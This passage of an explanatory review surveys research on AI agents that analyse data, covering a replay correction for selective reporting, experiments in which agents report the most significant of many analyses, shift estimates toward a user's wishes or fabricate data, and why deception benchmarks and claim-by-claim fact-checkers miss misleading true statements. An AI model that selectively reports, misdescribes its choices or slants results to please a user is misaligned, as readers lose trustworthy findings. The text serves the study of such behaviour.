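4. Fresh agents receive the original prompt and one subsample each. The researcher counts how often they choose the original analysis again.

Let *a* be the share of agents that choose the analysis again on favourable subsamples, and *b* the share on unfavourable ones. If there is no effect, a p-value of *u* or lower turns up with probability *u*, so the overall rate at which agents choose the analysis is

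*s* = *ua* + (1 − *u*)*b*

The selection multiplier, λ, is *a*/*s*. It measures how much more often agents choose the analysis when its result looks good than they do overall. Bayes' rule then gives the chance of such a low p-value among the cases in which an agent reports this analysis:

Pr(*p* ≤ *u* | chosen) = Pr(*p* ≤ *u*) × Pr(chosen | *p* ≤ *u*) / Pr(chosen) = *u* × *a*/*s* = *u*λ

The corrected p-value is the reported p-value multiplied by λ, the rate at which fresh agents choose the same analysis on favourable subsamples divided by their overall rate of choosing it. Suppose an agent reports a p-value of 0.02, and fresh agents choose the same analysis on 30% of favourable subsamples and 10% of unfavourable ones. The overall rate is 0.02 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.10 = 0.104, so λ is 0.30/0.104, or about 2.9. The corrected p-value is about 0.058, which is no longer significant at the 0.05 level.

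If agents choose the analysis equally often in both groups, λ is 1 and the original p-value does not change. If they never choose it on unfavourable subsamples, the corrected p-value is 1, so the result is no evidence of an effect.

After this correction and an allowance for the limited number of reruns, GPT-6-Luna's rate of significant findings fell from 98% to 5.1% in the simulated trials and from 97% to 5.9% in the altered real data. The typical multiplier in the simulated trials was about 19, so the agent almost never returned to its chosen analysis when the result was unfavourable.

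The corrected test also misses some real effects. When the simulated programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test chosen in advance detected the effect 79% of the time and the corrected test about half the time. At 9.6 points, the rates were 99% and 88%.

The method requires a lot of computation, since the main simulation used 640 reruns for each analysis. For 19 of the 99 analyses, no rerun chose the original analysis again, so the method gave no estimate. It also assumes that agents describe their analyses accurately and that they select among small samples much as they do among large ones. It corrects only for the agent's selection, so it can't detect when a user asks five times and keeps the best answer.

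### Immigration and the minimum wage

Gunsilius and colleagues then applied the method to two real questions. For the first, they gave GPT-6-Luna survey answers from 154,921 people in 46 countries. In the prompt, a fictional researcher at a pro-immigration think tank asked for the most compelling finding on immigration and support for welfare.

The agent ran the same regression for six questions about welfare. After the first, it wrote in its log that the others were only a "breadth check" and not a response to the first result. It then chose the question about government support for the unemployed because that question had "the clearest negative estimate". Support was 4.6 points lower on a 100-point scale where the share of immigrants was 10 percentage points higher (p = 0.0123).

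Fresh agents chose this analysis again on 79 of 500 favourable subsamples (15.8%) and 32 of 500 unfavourable ones (6.4%). The agent's choice therefore depended on the results, even though it had tried to limit its search to six outcomes. The overall rate is 6.5%, which gives a λ of 2.42 and a corrected p-value of about 0.030, so the finding remains significant.

The agent favoured the statistically strongest result, whichever side it helped. All six estimates were negative, and the agent led with the clearest of them, although its client, a pro-immigration think tank, would presumably have preferred another answer. It led with this analysis in 13 of 20 runs on the full data, compared with 11 of 20 when the prompt came from an anti-immigration organisation.

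The second application used data from a 1994 study by the economists David Card and Alan Krueger. They compared fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, where the minimum wage had risen from $4.25 to $5.05, with restaurants in neighbouring Pennsylvania. The agent was prompted to give the most statistically compelling finding among the analyses it could justify.

GPT-6-Luna reported that the minimum-wage rise had added 2.97 employees per restaurant, with a p-value of 0.025. Card and Krueger's main estimate was 2.30, with a p-value of 0.055. The agent left out managers, calculated the margin of error differently and did not drop the same restaurants. An economist could defend each of these choices. The correction multiplied the agent's p-value by 1.72, raising it to 0.043. After allowing for the limited number of reruns, the result was just short of significance.

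Agents could count employees in several ways and could choose whether to adjust for the restaurant chain. The reruns show that they chose each of these options between 2 and 12.6 times as often when it gave the most significant result. A different model, GPT-6.1-Sol, still judged 98.5% of the analyses methodologically sound. A reviewer who examines one analysis at a time may therefore miss the bias, which lies in which sound analysis the agent reports.

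GPT-6.1-Sol had a multiplier of 1.98 on these data, while Claude Sonnet 5.5's was almost exactly 1. On the full dataset, Claude did not lead with the strongest result, writing that it had looked at about 30 results and that choosing the one with the smallest p-value would overstate the evidence. It mentioned Card and Krueger's study in 18.7% of its logs, so familiarity with the study might explain its multiplier. Disguising the data hardly changed the multiplier, however, which makes that explanation less likely. But the same model reported a false significant finding in 74% of the simulated trials.

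### What agents refuse to do

Agents are more careful when a request sounds like misconduct. In *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (2026), Asher, Malzahn and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2-Codex analyse data from four published political-science studies that had found little or no effect. Across 640 runs, they varied how the prompt framed the research and how hard it pressed for a significant result.

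Balani and Panda (2026) write in *Reporting Under Pressure* that two agents' estimates stayed stable under ordinary prompts. When a prompt asked directly for significant results, the agents refused, calling it scientific misconduct, and their estimates still did not change. But when a prompt asked for much the same search in more respectable terms, both agents searched systematically through possible analyses and reported inflated estimates. The inflation was larger when the study design left the analyst more choices.

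The refusals therefore seem to depend more on whether the agent recognises the request as misconduct than on what the analysis would involve. This would also explain why newer agents selected so freely in the experiment by Gunsilius and colleagues, where the prompt asked for something "compelling" and "defensible". The two experiments differ in other ways, including the models and the data, so the comparison is only suggestive.

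Balani and Panda's own experiment gave a model no analyses to choose from. It received a finished summary of a study's results and had to explain them. There were four versions of the summary and four prompts, with 30 responses for each combination. One prompt told the model to search for any positive signal and to make the most persuasive case for it. A second language model, which knew the correct interpretation, judged the responses. These are its verdicts for that prompt:

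| What the results showed | Wrong conclusion | Slanted tone |
|---|---|---|
| A clear effect | 3% | 47% |
| An apparent effect explained by something else | 0% | 13% |
| No effect, in a study large enough to find one | 0% | 90% |
| No clear effect, in a study too small to tell | 100% | 97% |

Most of the responses behind the 100% figure treated the small study as good evidence of no effect, which 24 observations cannot establish. Across all 480 responses, the judge found only five that made the results look better than they were. The high figures in the last column do not show flattery, because "slanted" covers language that was too negative as well as too positive.

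The most damaging prompt demanded harsh criticism and led the model to cast unjustified doubt on a clear effect in 97% of responses. The judge also marked nearly all of those responses as keeping the correct conclusion and changing only the tone. That contradicts the label of unjustified doubt, so the percentages are less exact than they look.

A model given one fixed set of results rarely inflated them, even when told to be persuasive. The inflated findings in the other experiments came from agents that could choose from many results.

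### The same estimates with a different verdict

An agent can also keep its estimates the same but change the conclusion it draws from them. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave Claude Code (running Opus 4.7) and Codex (running GPT 5.5) the hypothesis that more immigration reduces public support for social policy. Each agent tested it 20 times on data from an international survey. Earlier, 73 research teams had tested it on the same survey, with results ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive.

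Under a neutral prompt, the agents did not search for a statistically significant result. Claude Code produced an average of 53 estimates per run and Codex 18, compared with 16 for a sample of 20 human teams. In each group, most estimates were compatible with no effect, including 77% of Claude Code's.

Alizadeh and colleagues then added an anti-immigration view to the prompt as the researcher's own. The agents changed many of their methods, but their estimates as a whole and their verdicts stayed the same. But among the human teams, researchers' views on immigration had been associated with both their methods and their conclusions.

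When Claude Code was explicitly instructed to look for findings that supported the hypothesis, the share of its runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%, while its estimates remained essentially unchanged. A sound analysis needs a rule for turning many estimates into one verdict, such as counting the hypothesis as supported only if four out of six estimates are negative and significant. Claude Code left out this rule rather than adopting a weaker one.

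Without a rule, an agent could find many estimates to support either verdict. About 19% of Claude Code's estimates under the neutral prompt were negative and significant, or roughly ten in an average run. An agent that reports only those ten and omits the other 43 can support the hypothesis with correct figures.

Newer models also seem to resist political steering better than older ones. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which agents adopted pro- or anti-immigration personas. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents found significant negative effects and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents found significant positive ones. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its persona. But GPT-6-Luna also reported false findings in 98% of the simulated trials, so a model that resists political steering can still give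 in to a request for a striking result.

### Are better analysts easier to sway?

Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, argue that the models that analyse data most accurately are often the most influenced by what a user wants. They simulated prices at 50 hospitals, 18 of which had merged with others. The mergers gradually raised prices by 8% in cardiology, 10% in maternity and 7% in emergency care, and had no effect in three other departments.

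Fourteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI analysed the data under three prompts. In one, the user wanted to determine whether hospitals raise prices after a merger. In another, the user wanted to show that they do, and in the third, that they do not. The models also analysed a second version of the data, relabelled as shop revenues, and gave 2,160 responses in total.

Several figures for the price rise are correct. By the end of the period, prices had risen by about 8.3% in the affected departments and 4.2% across all six. The average rise over the whole period after the merger, including the early months when little had changed, is about 2%. An analyst who wants the mergers to look harmless can quote the 2% figure without making a mistake.

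The strongest models shifted their estimates towards the result the user wanted. When the user wanted to show that prices had not risen, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 gave estimates much closer to zero. Allen and Peterson did not separate correct but convenient figures from errors, so it is unclear how much of the shift came from models choosing convenient figures and how much came from mistakes.

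Their evidence that ability and pliability go together is weaker. They measured pliability for each department as

(*N* − *P*) / *N*

where *N* is the model's average estimate under the neutral prompt and *P* its average when the user wanted to show no increase. If the estimate falls from 8% to 2%, the result is 0.75. In the three departments where nothing happened, however, an accurate model's neutral estimate is close to zero, and dividing by it can turn a trivial change into a huge one. A fall from 0.1% to −0.1% gives a result of 2. The measure is therefore least reliable for the most accurate models. Weak models may also look steadier than they are, because erratic estimates can hide a shift.

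The newer results from Gunsilius and colleagues show the opposite pattern. Claude Opus 5.5 reported fewer false findings than the less capable Sonnet 5.5, and GPT-6.1-Sol fewer than GPT-6-Luna. Their prompt asked for a compelling finding rather than a particular conclusion, so both patterns could be real. Either way, choosing a more capable model does not guarantee that selective reporting will be avoided, since even Opus 5.5 reported a false finding more than half the time.

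### Disclosed, undisclosed and denied selection

Selecting the flattering result misleads readers much less if they know about it. An agent can disclose in its report that it tried several analyses, leave this out, or deny that the results influenced which one it chose.

In the simulated trials, nearly all reports of a significant finding by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol included a correction for the number of tests, which these models typically counted as between 312 and 378. GPT-6-Luna included a correction in only 58% of such reports. But no agent ever returned the corrected p-value as its finding. Depending on the agent, the opening of the report gave the corrected figure for only 7% to 25% of the significant findings, and 31% to 85% of the openings gave no concrete reason for doubt. Someone who reads only the first paragraph probably won't learn that the finding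 is weak, even when the full report shows it.

Correcting for the number of tests is also crude. The simplest method multiplies the p-value by that number. In one run on the minimum-wage data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 tests and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, which would leave the finding far from statistically significant. The replay method raised the same p-value only to 0.053. Sol's count ranged from 6 to 194 in reruns on subsamples, so the size of the correction depended heavily on what the agent happened to try. A count also omits the analyses that the agent would have tried if the data had looked different.

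A better form of disclosure is to record the search and then test the chosen result on new data. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, does this for economic forecasting. Agents search freely for better ways to combine forecasts, the system logs what they try, and a final test uses data held back from the search. A method that did well only by luck will probably fail that test.

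The computer scientist Nihar Shah and colleagues examined two other systems, Agent Laboratory and the AI Scientist v2, which carry out machine-learning research. According to Library Learning Space, Shah reported that both had run an experiment several times and presented only the best outcome without saying so, and that they had also made up data. Claude Code's missing decision rule is harder to notice, because a reader can see the estimates but not the standard the agent should have used to judge them.

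GPT-6-Luna's "breadth check" remark in the immigration analysis comes closest to denying that the results influenced its choice. The remark may have accurately described the plan when the agent wrote it, after running one of six regressions. The agent then compared all six and picked the clearest, and it logged that reason too. A user who relied on the first remark would have been misled, because the reruns show that the results did affect the choice.

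## Would a check for false statements catch a misleading number?

A check for false statements misses a misleading number when every sentence around it is true. For example, a fact-checker could recalculate every estimate a coding agent reported and find no mistakes, even if the agent had left out all the unfavourable ones. Only some definitions of deception in AI research cover such a report, and even researchers with a broad definition often count false answers in practice.

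### Definitions of deception

Some definitions require a false statement. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of lie detectors for language models, looks only for "knowing falsehoods", where a model asserts something it believes to be false, and explicitly excludes "misleading but true statements". This narrow scope avoids some hard problems, such as proving what a model intended, and the paper reports that it still covers many of the most conspicuous kinds of misbehaviour. According to *The Secret Agenda* (2025), Verma and colleagues define deception as a "divergence from factual truth" that serves a goal, which also seems to require something untrue.

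Other definitions require only that someone is led to a false belief. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines deception as outputs that "systematically induce or maintain false beliefs in recipients". This definition, adopted from an earlier survey by Park and colleagues, applies whether or not a model can intend anything. One badly chosen axis might not be systematic, but a habit of truncating axes would be. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) calls a response deceptive when it "systematically misleads" to serve an objective other than informing the user truthfully. Ward and colleagues, whose work *The Secret Agenda* also summarises, write of "intentionally communicating a false belief".

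Small differences in the wording of a definition can decide whether a misleading chart counts as deception. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2025) starts from a psychological definition of human deception that covers attempts to conceal or fabricate information or "manipulate in any other way", including by nonverbal means. Its own definition for language models keeps only attempts to "conceal or fabricate factual information". Leaving out a baseline figure conceals information, but a truncated axis with correct labels neither hides nor invents a value, so it probably falls outside the narrower definition.

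None of these definitions mentions charts. The last two columns of the table show how their wording would apply.

| Definition | Key words | Truncated axis | Omitted baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Telling FIBS* | "knowing falsehoods" | No | No |
| Verma and colleagues | "divergence from factual truth" | Probably not | Probably not |
| Wu and colleagues, for language models | "conceal or fabricate" | Doubtful | Yes, if deliberate |
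| Psychological definition, for people | "manipulate in any other way" | Yes, if deliberate | Yes, if deliberate |
| Ward and colleagues | "communicating a false belief" | Yes, if deliberate | Yes, if deliberate |
| Asad and colleagues | "systematically misleads" | Yes, if it serves another objective | Yes, if it serves another objective |
| Shi and colleagues | "induce or maintain false beliefs" | Yes | Yes |

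### Broad definitions, narrow scores

Researchers may define deception broadly but measure only part of it. Wu and colleagues give a model a list of who can contact whom and ask whether one person can reach another. They score deceptive behaviour by how often the model gets a hard question wrong but a simpler, related one right. A correct answer to the hard question therefore never counts as deceptive, although their definition includes concealment.

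Asad and colleagues tested three open models with five prompts. Three asked for an incorrect answer, and none asked for a correct answer that would mislead. Another model, GPT-5-Nano, then compared each reply and its reasoning with a reference answer. A reply that matched the reference counted as honest unless there was separate evidence of an attempt to mislead.

The team found that models often rated their own deceptive replies as unlikely to be correct. This rating separated deceptive replies from others with an AUC of up to 0.99 when the prompt had asked for a falsehood, and up to 0.89 when it had not. It would probably fail to detect paltering, which is misleading someone with true statements, because a model that writes "up 44% in three years" from a table it has just read should rate that statement as correct.

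Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, use two measures, and only one of them can register paltering. Their Bullshit Index is

1 − |*r*|

where *r* is the correlation between how likely a model thinks each statement is to be true and whether it asserts that statement. A model that asserts what it believes and denies what it disbelieves has an *r* close to 1 and an index close to 0. That is the score of a sincere speaker, however selective the model is about which true statements it makes.

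The other measure used OpenAI's o3-mini to judge replies in 2,400 scenarios involving AI assistants. It covered four faults, including paltering. In one reply, GPT-4o-mini praised an investment fund's strong past returns but left out its high risks.

### Fabrication, omission and pragmatic distortion

Shi and colleagues distinguish three mechanisms of deception. Suppose a company sold 14,000 bicycles in 2021, then 9,000, 10,000, 11,000 and 13,000 over the next four years. Fabrication means producing false content, such as a claim that the company sold 15,000 in 2025. Omission means failing to give relevant true information, such as the figure for 2021. Pragmatic distortion means misleading with technically true statements, through framing, selective emphasis or what a listener will naturally infer. "Sales are up 44% since 2022" is an example if it leads readers to think that the company is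 selling more than it used to. That statement also leaves out the 2021 figure, so the categories can overlap.

The team then classified 50 benchmarks. They report that all of them test fabrication, nine (18%) test omission, and only three (6%) test pragmatic distortion, none as its main subject. Their full list differs slightly. It marks ten benchmarks for omission, including AbstentionBench, which it does not mark for fabrication.

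The three benchmarks that touch on pragmatic distortion have little to do with statistics. WOLF records misdirection in a game of hidden roles, ELEPHANT tests whether models flatter users by accepting their view of a situation, and PersuSafety tests unethical persuasion. The ten benchmarks on omission mostly concern things like unstated uncertainty, hidden abilities and secrets kept in negotiations.

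The survey slightly understates the coverage. It omits the benchmark by Liang and colleagues, which would be a fourth benchmark for pragmatic distortion, and it is limited to text, so it excludes the chart experiments. It still shows that a model could score well on most honesty tests while regularly leaving out the baseline.

Shi and colleagues think the imbalance exists because false statements are much easier to score. A benchmark can compare a false statement with a stored answer. Testing for omission requires someone to specify what the model should have mentioned, and testing for pragmatic distortion requires someone to work out what readers would infer.

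### Checking a paragraph claim by claim

Many automatic fact-checkers split a text into small claims, compare each with the evidence and report the share that the evidence supports. The same invented sales figures show what this method misses. Suppose the company writes:

*We sold 13,000 bicycles in 2025, up from 11,000 in 2024. Sales have risen every year since 2022 and are now 44% higher than they were then.*

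A fact-checker with the complete sales record would reach these verdicts:

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The company sold 13,000 bicycles in 2025 | 13,000 | Supported |
| It sold 11,000 in 2024 | 11,000 | Supported |
| Sales have risen every year since 2022 | 9,000, 10,000, 11,000, 13,000 | Supported |
| Sales were 44% higher in 2025 than in 2022 | 13,000 / 9,000 = 1.44 | Supported |

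The paragraph scores four out of four. A reader may wrongly conclude that the company is selling more bicycles than ever, but the fact-checker doesn't test that claim because it isn't in the paragraph. Adding that the company sold 14,000 in 2021 would make the paragraph honest, but the score would still be 100%, at five out of five.

In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) tested this weakness with stories. They had GPT-4o-mini split each of 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes into events and retell the events in a different order. In their example, a man is violent before his girlfriend leaves him and goes out with someone else. The retelling puts her going out with someone else first, so she seems to have provoked him.

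FactScore, a well-known checker that tests each claim separately, distinguished the true summaries from the reordered ones with an AUC of 0.505, barely better than guessing. GPT-4o-mini, the model FactScore used for its checks, scored 0.642 when it judged the whole text at once, the highest of any existing method in the test.

These stories are an imperfect match for a misleading statistic, because a retelling that implies the wrong order has arguably stated something false. A checker can catch that error by treating the order as one more claim. Zheng and colleagues built such a checker, and it did better than the other claim-by-claim methods. It would not help with the bicycle paragraph, because every figure there is given with its correct year.

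### Looking for what a claim leaves out

A fact-checker can also look for evidence that the claim does not mention. Tang, Wang and Tung (2025), in *The Missing Parts*, built a system called TRACER that adds this step to existing fact-checkers. For the bicycle paragraph, it would work roughly as follows:

1. It sorts the evidence into what the paragraph mentions and what it omits, which here includes the 14,000 for 2021.
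2. It infers the message that the paragraph is meant to convey, perhaps that the company is doing better than ever.
3. It lists what would have to be true for that message to hold, such as that sales had not been higher before.
4. It checks whether any of the omitted evidence bears on those assumptions. If the evidence undermines the message, it changes the verdict from true to half-true or false.

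One of the team's real examples has the same structure. A politician claimed, "Under the Obama economy, utility bills are higher." HiSS, a checker that splits claims into smaller ones, rated this true because bills had risen. TRACER found that electricity prices had risen faster under the previous president and changed the verdict to half-true.

On 2,000 political claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, HiSS recognised 37.9% of the half-truths alone and 66.8% with TRACER. Its precision rose only from 53.7% to 55.3%, so nearly half of the claims it labelled half-true still belonged in another category.

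The test also made one part of the task easier than it would be in practice, because the evidence came from PolitiFact's own articles, whose writers had already looked for missing context. A checker given only the bicycle paragraph would have to suspect that the 2021 figure matters and then find it.

### Factual correctness as a sign of honesty

Asking a language model whether a text is deceptive may not solve the problem, because models can mistake accuracy for honesty. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) collected short arguments in German and English from people who also reported their beliefs. An argument counted as deceptive if its writer did not believe it, whether or not it was true. For example, if someone thinks that camels store water in their humps but argues that they store fat, the argument counts as deceptive even though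 it is correct.

The basic prompt told the models that intention mattered more than factual accuracy, but Mistral-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B and GPT-4o-mini still tended to call the arguments truthful. The team grouped the reasons Mistral-7B gave for its wrong answers. It often judged deceptive arguments truthful, saying their claims were accurate. When it wrongly called honest arguments deceptive, its most common reason was that they misrepresented facts or science. It accepted one deceptive but factually correct argument about camels because "The author is stating accurate information". It did not check facts reliably either, since it also accepted arguments that camels' humps hold water.

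With more detailed prompts, the best F1 scores on these arguments were mostly between 0.53 and 0.57, compared with about 0.50 for guessing. Larger models, including GPT-4o, did little better. The models may have scored low because the texts don't reveal what their writers believed. The usual linguistic signs of lying had almost no correlation with deception in these texts.

The model's reasons are more informative than its scores, though they come from a single small, old model. This kind of deception also differs from paltering, because a manager who writes "up 44% since 2022" believes the figure. But a model that takes correct facts as a sign of honesty will probably accept the bicycle paragraph, as a claim-by-claim checker does.

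### Measuring the gap in beliefs

A test could catch the paragraph by measuring what readers believe after reading it. Researchers would randomly assign readers to see either the paragraph or the full data, then ask both groups the same question. If the paragraph describes the data fairly, the two groups should give similar answers.

For example, the question could be how much yearly sales changed between 2021 and 2025. These results are invented:

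| What readers saw | Average answer |
|---|---|
| The paragraph | +38% |
| All five yearly figures | −7% |

The gap is 38 − (−7), or 45 percentage points. Suppose each group has 100 people, and the answers in each have a standard deviation of 30 points. The margin of error is then

1.96 × √(30²/100 + 30²/100) ≈ 8.3

so the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 37 to 53 points. Chance could not plausibly explain it.

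Part of the gap could reflect ignorance, because people who have read nothing about the company would also guess wrong. A third group that sees only the question would allow researchers to separate the two. Let *m* be the average answer after the message, *d* the average with the full data and *n* the average with neither. The message has moved readers away from the full-data answer by

|*m* − *d*| − |*n* − *d*|

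If the third group's average guess is +5%, this comes to 45 − 12, or 33 points. A negative result would mean the message left readers better informed than before, even if it was incomplete.

Individual errors can cancel out in an average, as they did in the BBC News experiment on mushrooms, so a good test would also report how far a typical reader's answer is from the full-data answer.

Parts of this design already exist. The experiments that showed models the same data drawn in two ways made a similar comparison between their answers. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) introduces a measure called belief misalignment, the distance between a listener's beliefs and the truth after a possibly deceptive message. This measure compares beliefs with the truth directly, so it needs no second group of readers. A full-data group becomes useful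 when a question has no single correct answer, such as how well the company is doing on a scale from 0 to 100.

The same test could show whether a model misleads more when asked to persuade. For each of many datasets, the model would write one message under a neutral prompt and another under a prompt to persuade, and researchers would compare the gaps. Models could replace human readers to save money, but people would have to check a sample, since models and people are not always misled by the same charts.

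### Is "misleading" a matter of judgement?

One objection to any such test is that whether a message misleads depends on what is relevant and what the reader already knows. The bicycle paragraph will not mislead a shareholder who remembers 2021, and it gives a good answer to someone who only wants to know whether the recovery since 2022 has continued.

People labeling misleading statements had low agreement in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, and even lower agreement when Liang and colleagues asked them to judge paltering and the other faults. Krippendorff's alpha, which is read like Cohen's kappa, was between 0.03 and 0.18, little better than chance. The o3-mini judge matched the majority of human raters 70% to 90% of the time, but matching the majority means less when the raters disagree this much.

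Comparing two groups of readers avoids this problem because nobody has to judge the message or its author. The readers answer a question about bicycles, and the researchers subtract one group's average from the other's. Random assignment also accounts for what readers already know, because it spreads those who remember 2021 across both groups. If there are many of them, the gap between the averages will be small, which is the right result because the paragraph would not have misled them much. The result applies to the particular audience tested, so a message that passes with shareholders could still fail with the general public.

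The gap does not show intent, because a careless author who never looked at the 2021 figure could produce the same 45 points as one who meant to mislead. Shi and colleagues recommend varying the incentives, which would help distinguish the two. If a model's messages produce a large gap only when a false impression would serve the goal in its prompt, carelessness becomes a less likely explanation.

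The result also depends on which question researchers ask. The paragraph will pass if they ask whether sales rose between 2022 and 2025, because both groups will say yes, but it will fail badly if they ask about sales in 2021. Researchers who tried twenty questions and reported the one with the widest gap would be doing a specification search of their own, so they should choose the question before they see the messages. They also have to decide what counts as the full data. Sales of 14,000 in 2021 look normal for the company if the table starts there, but unusually high if sales from 2015 to 2020 never passed 8,000.

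Truncating an axis can make a change look bigger even to people who read the values correctly. Asking how large the change seems would therefore show a gap that asking about the values might miss, even when everyone has all the numbers.
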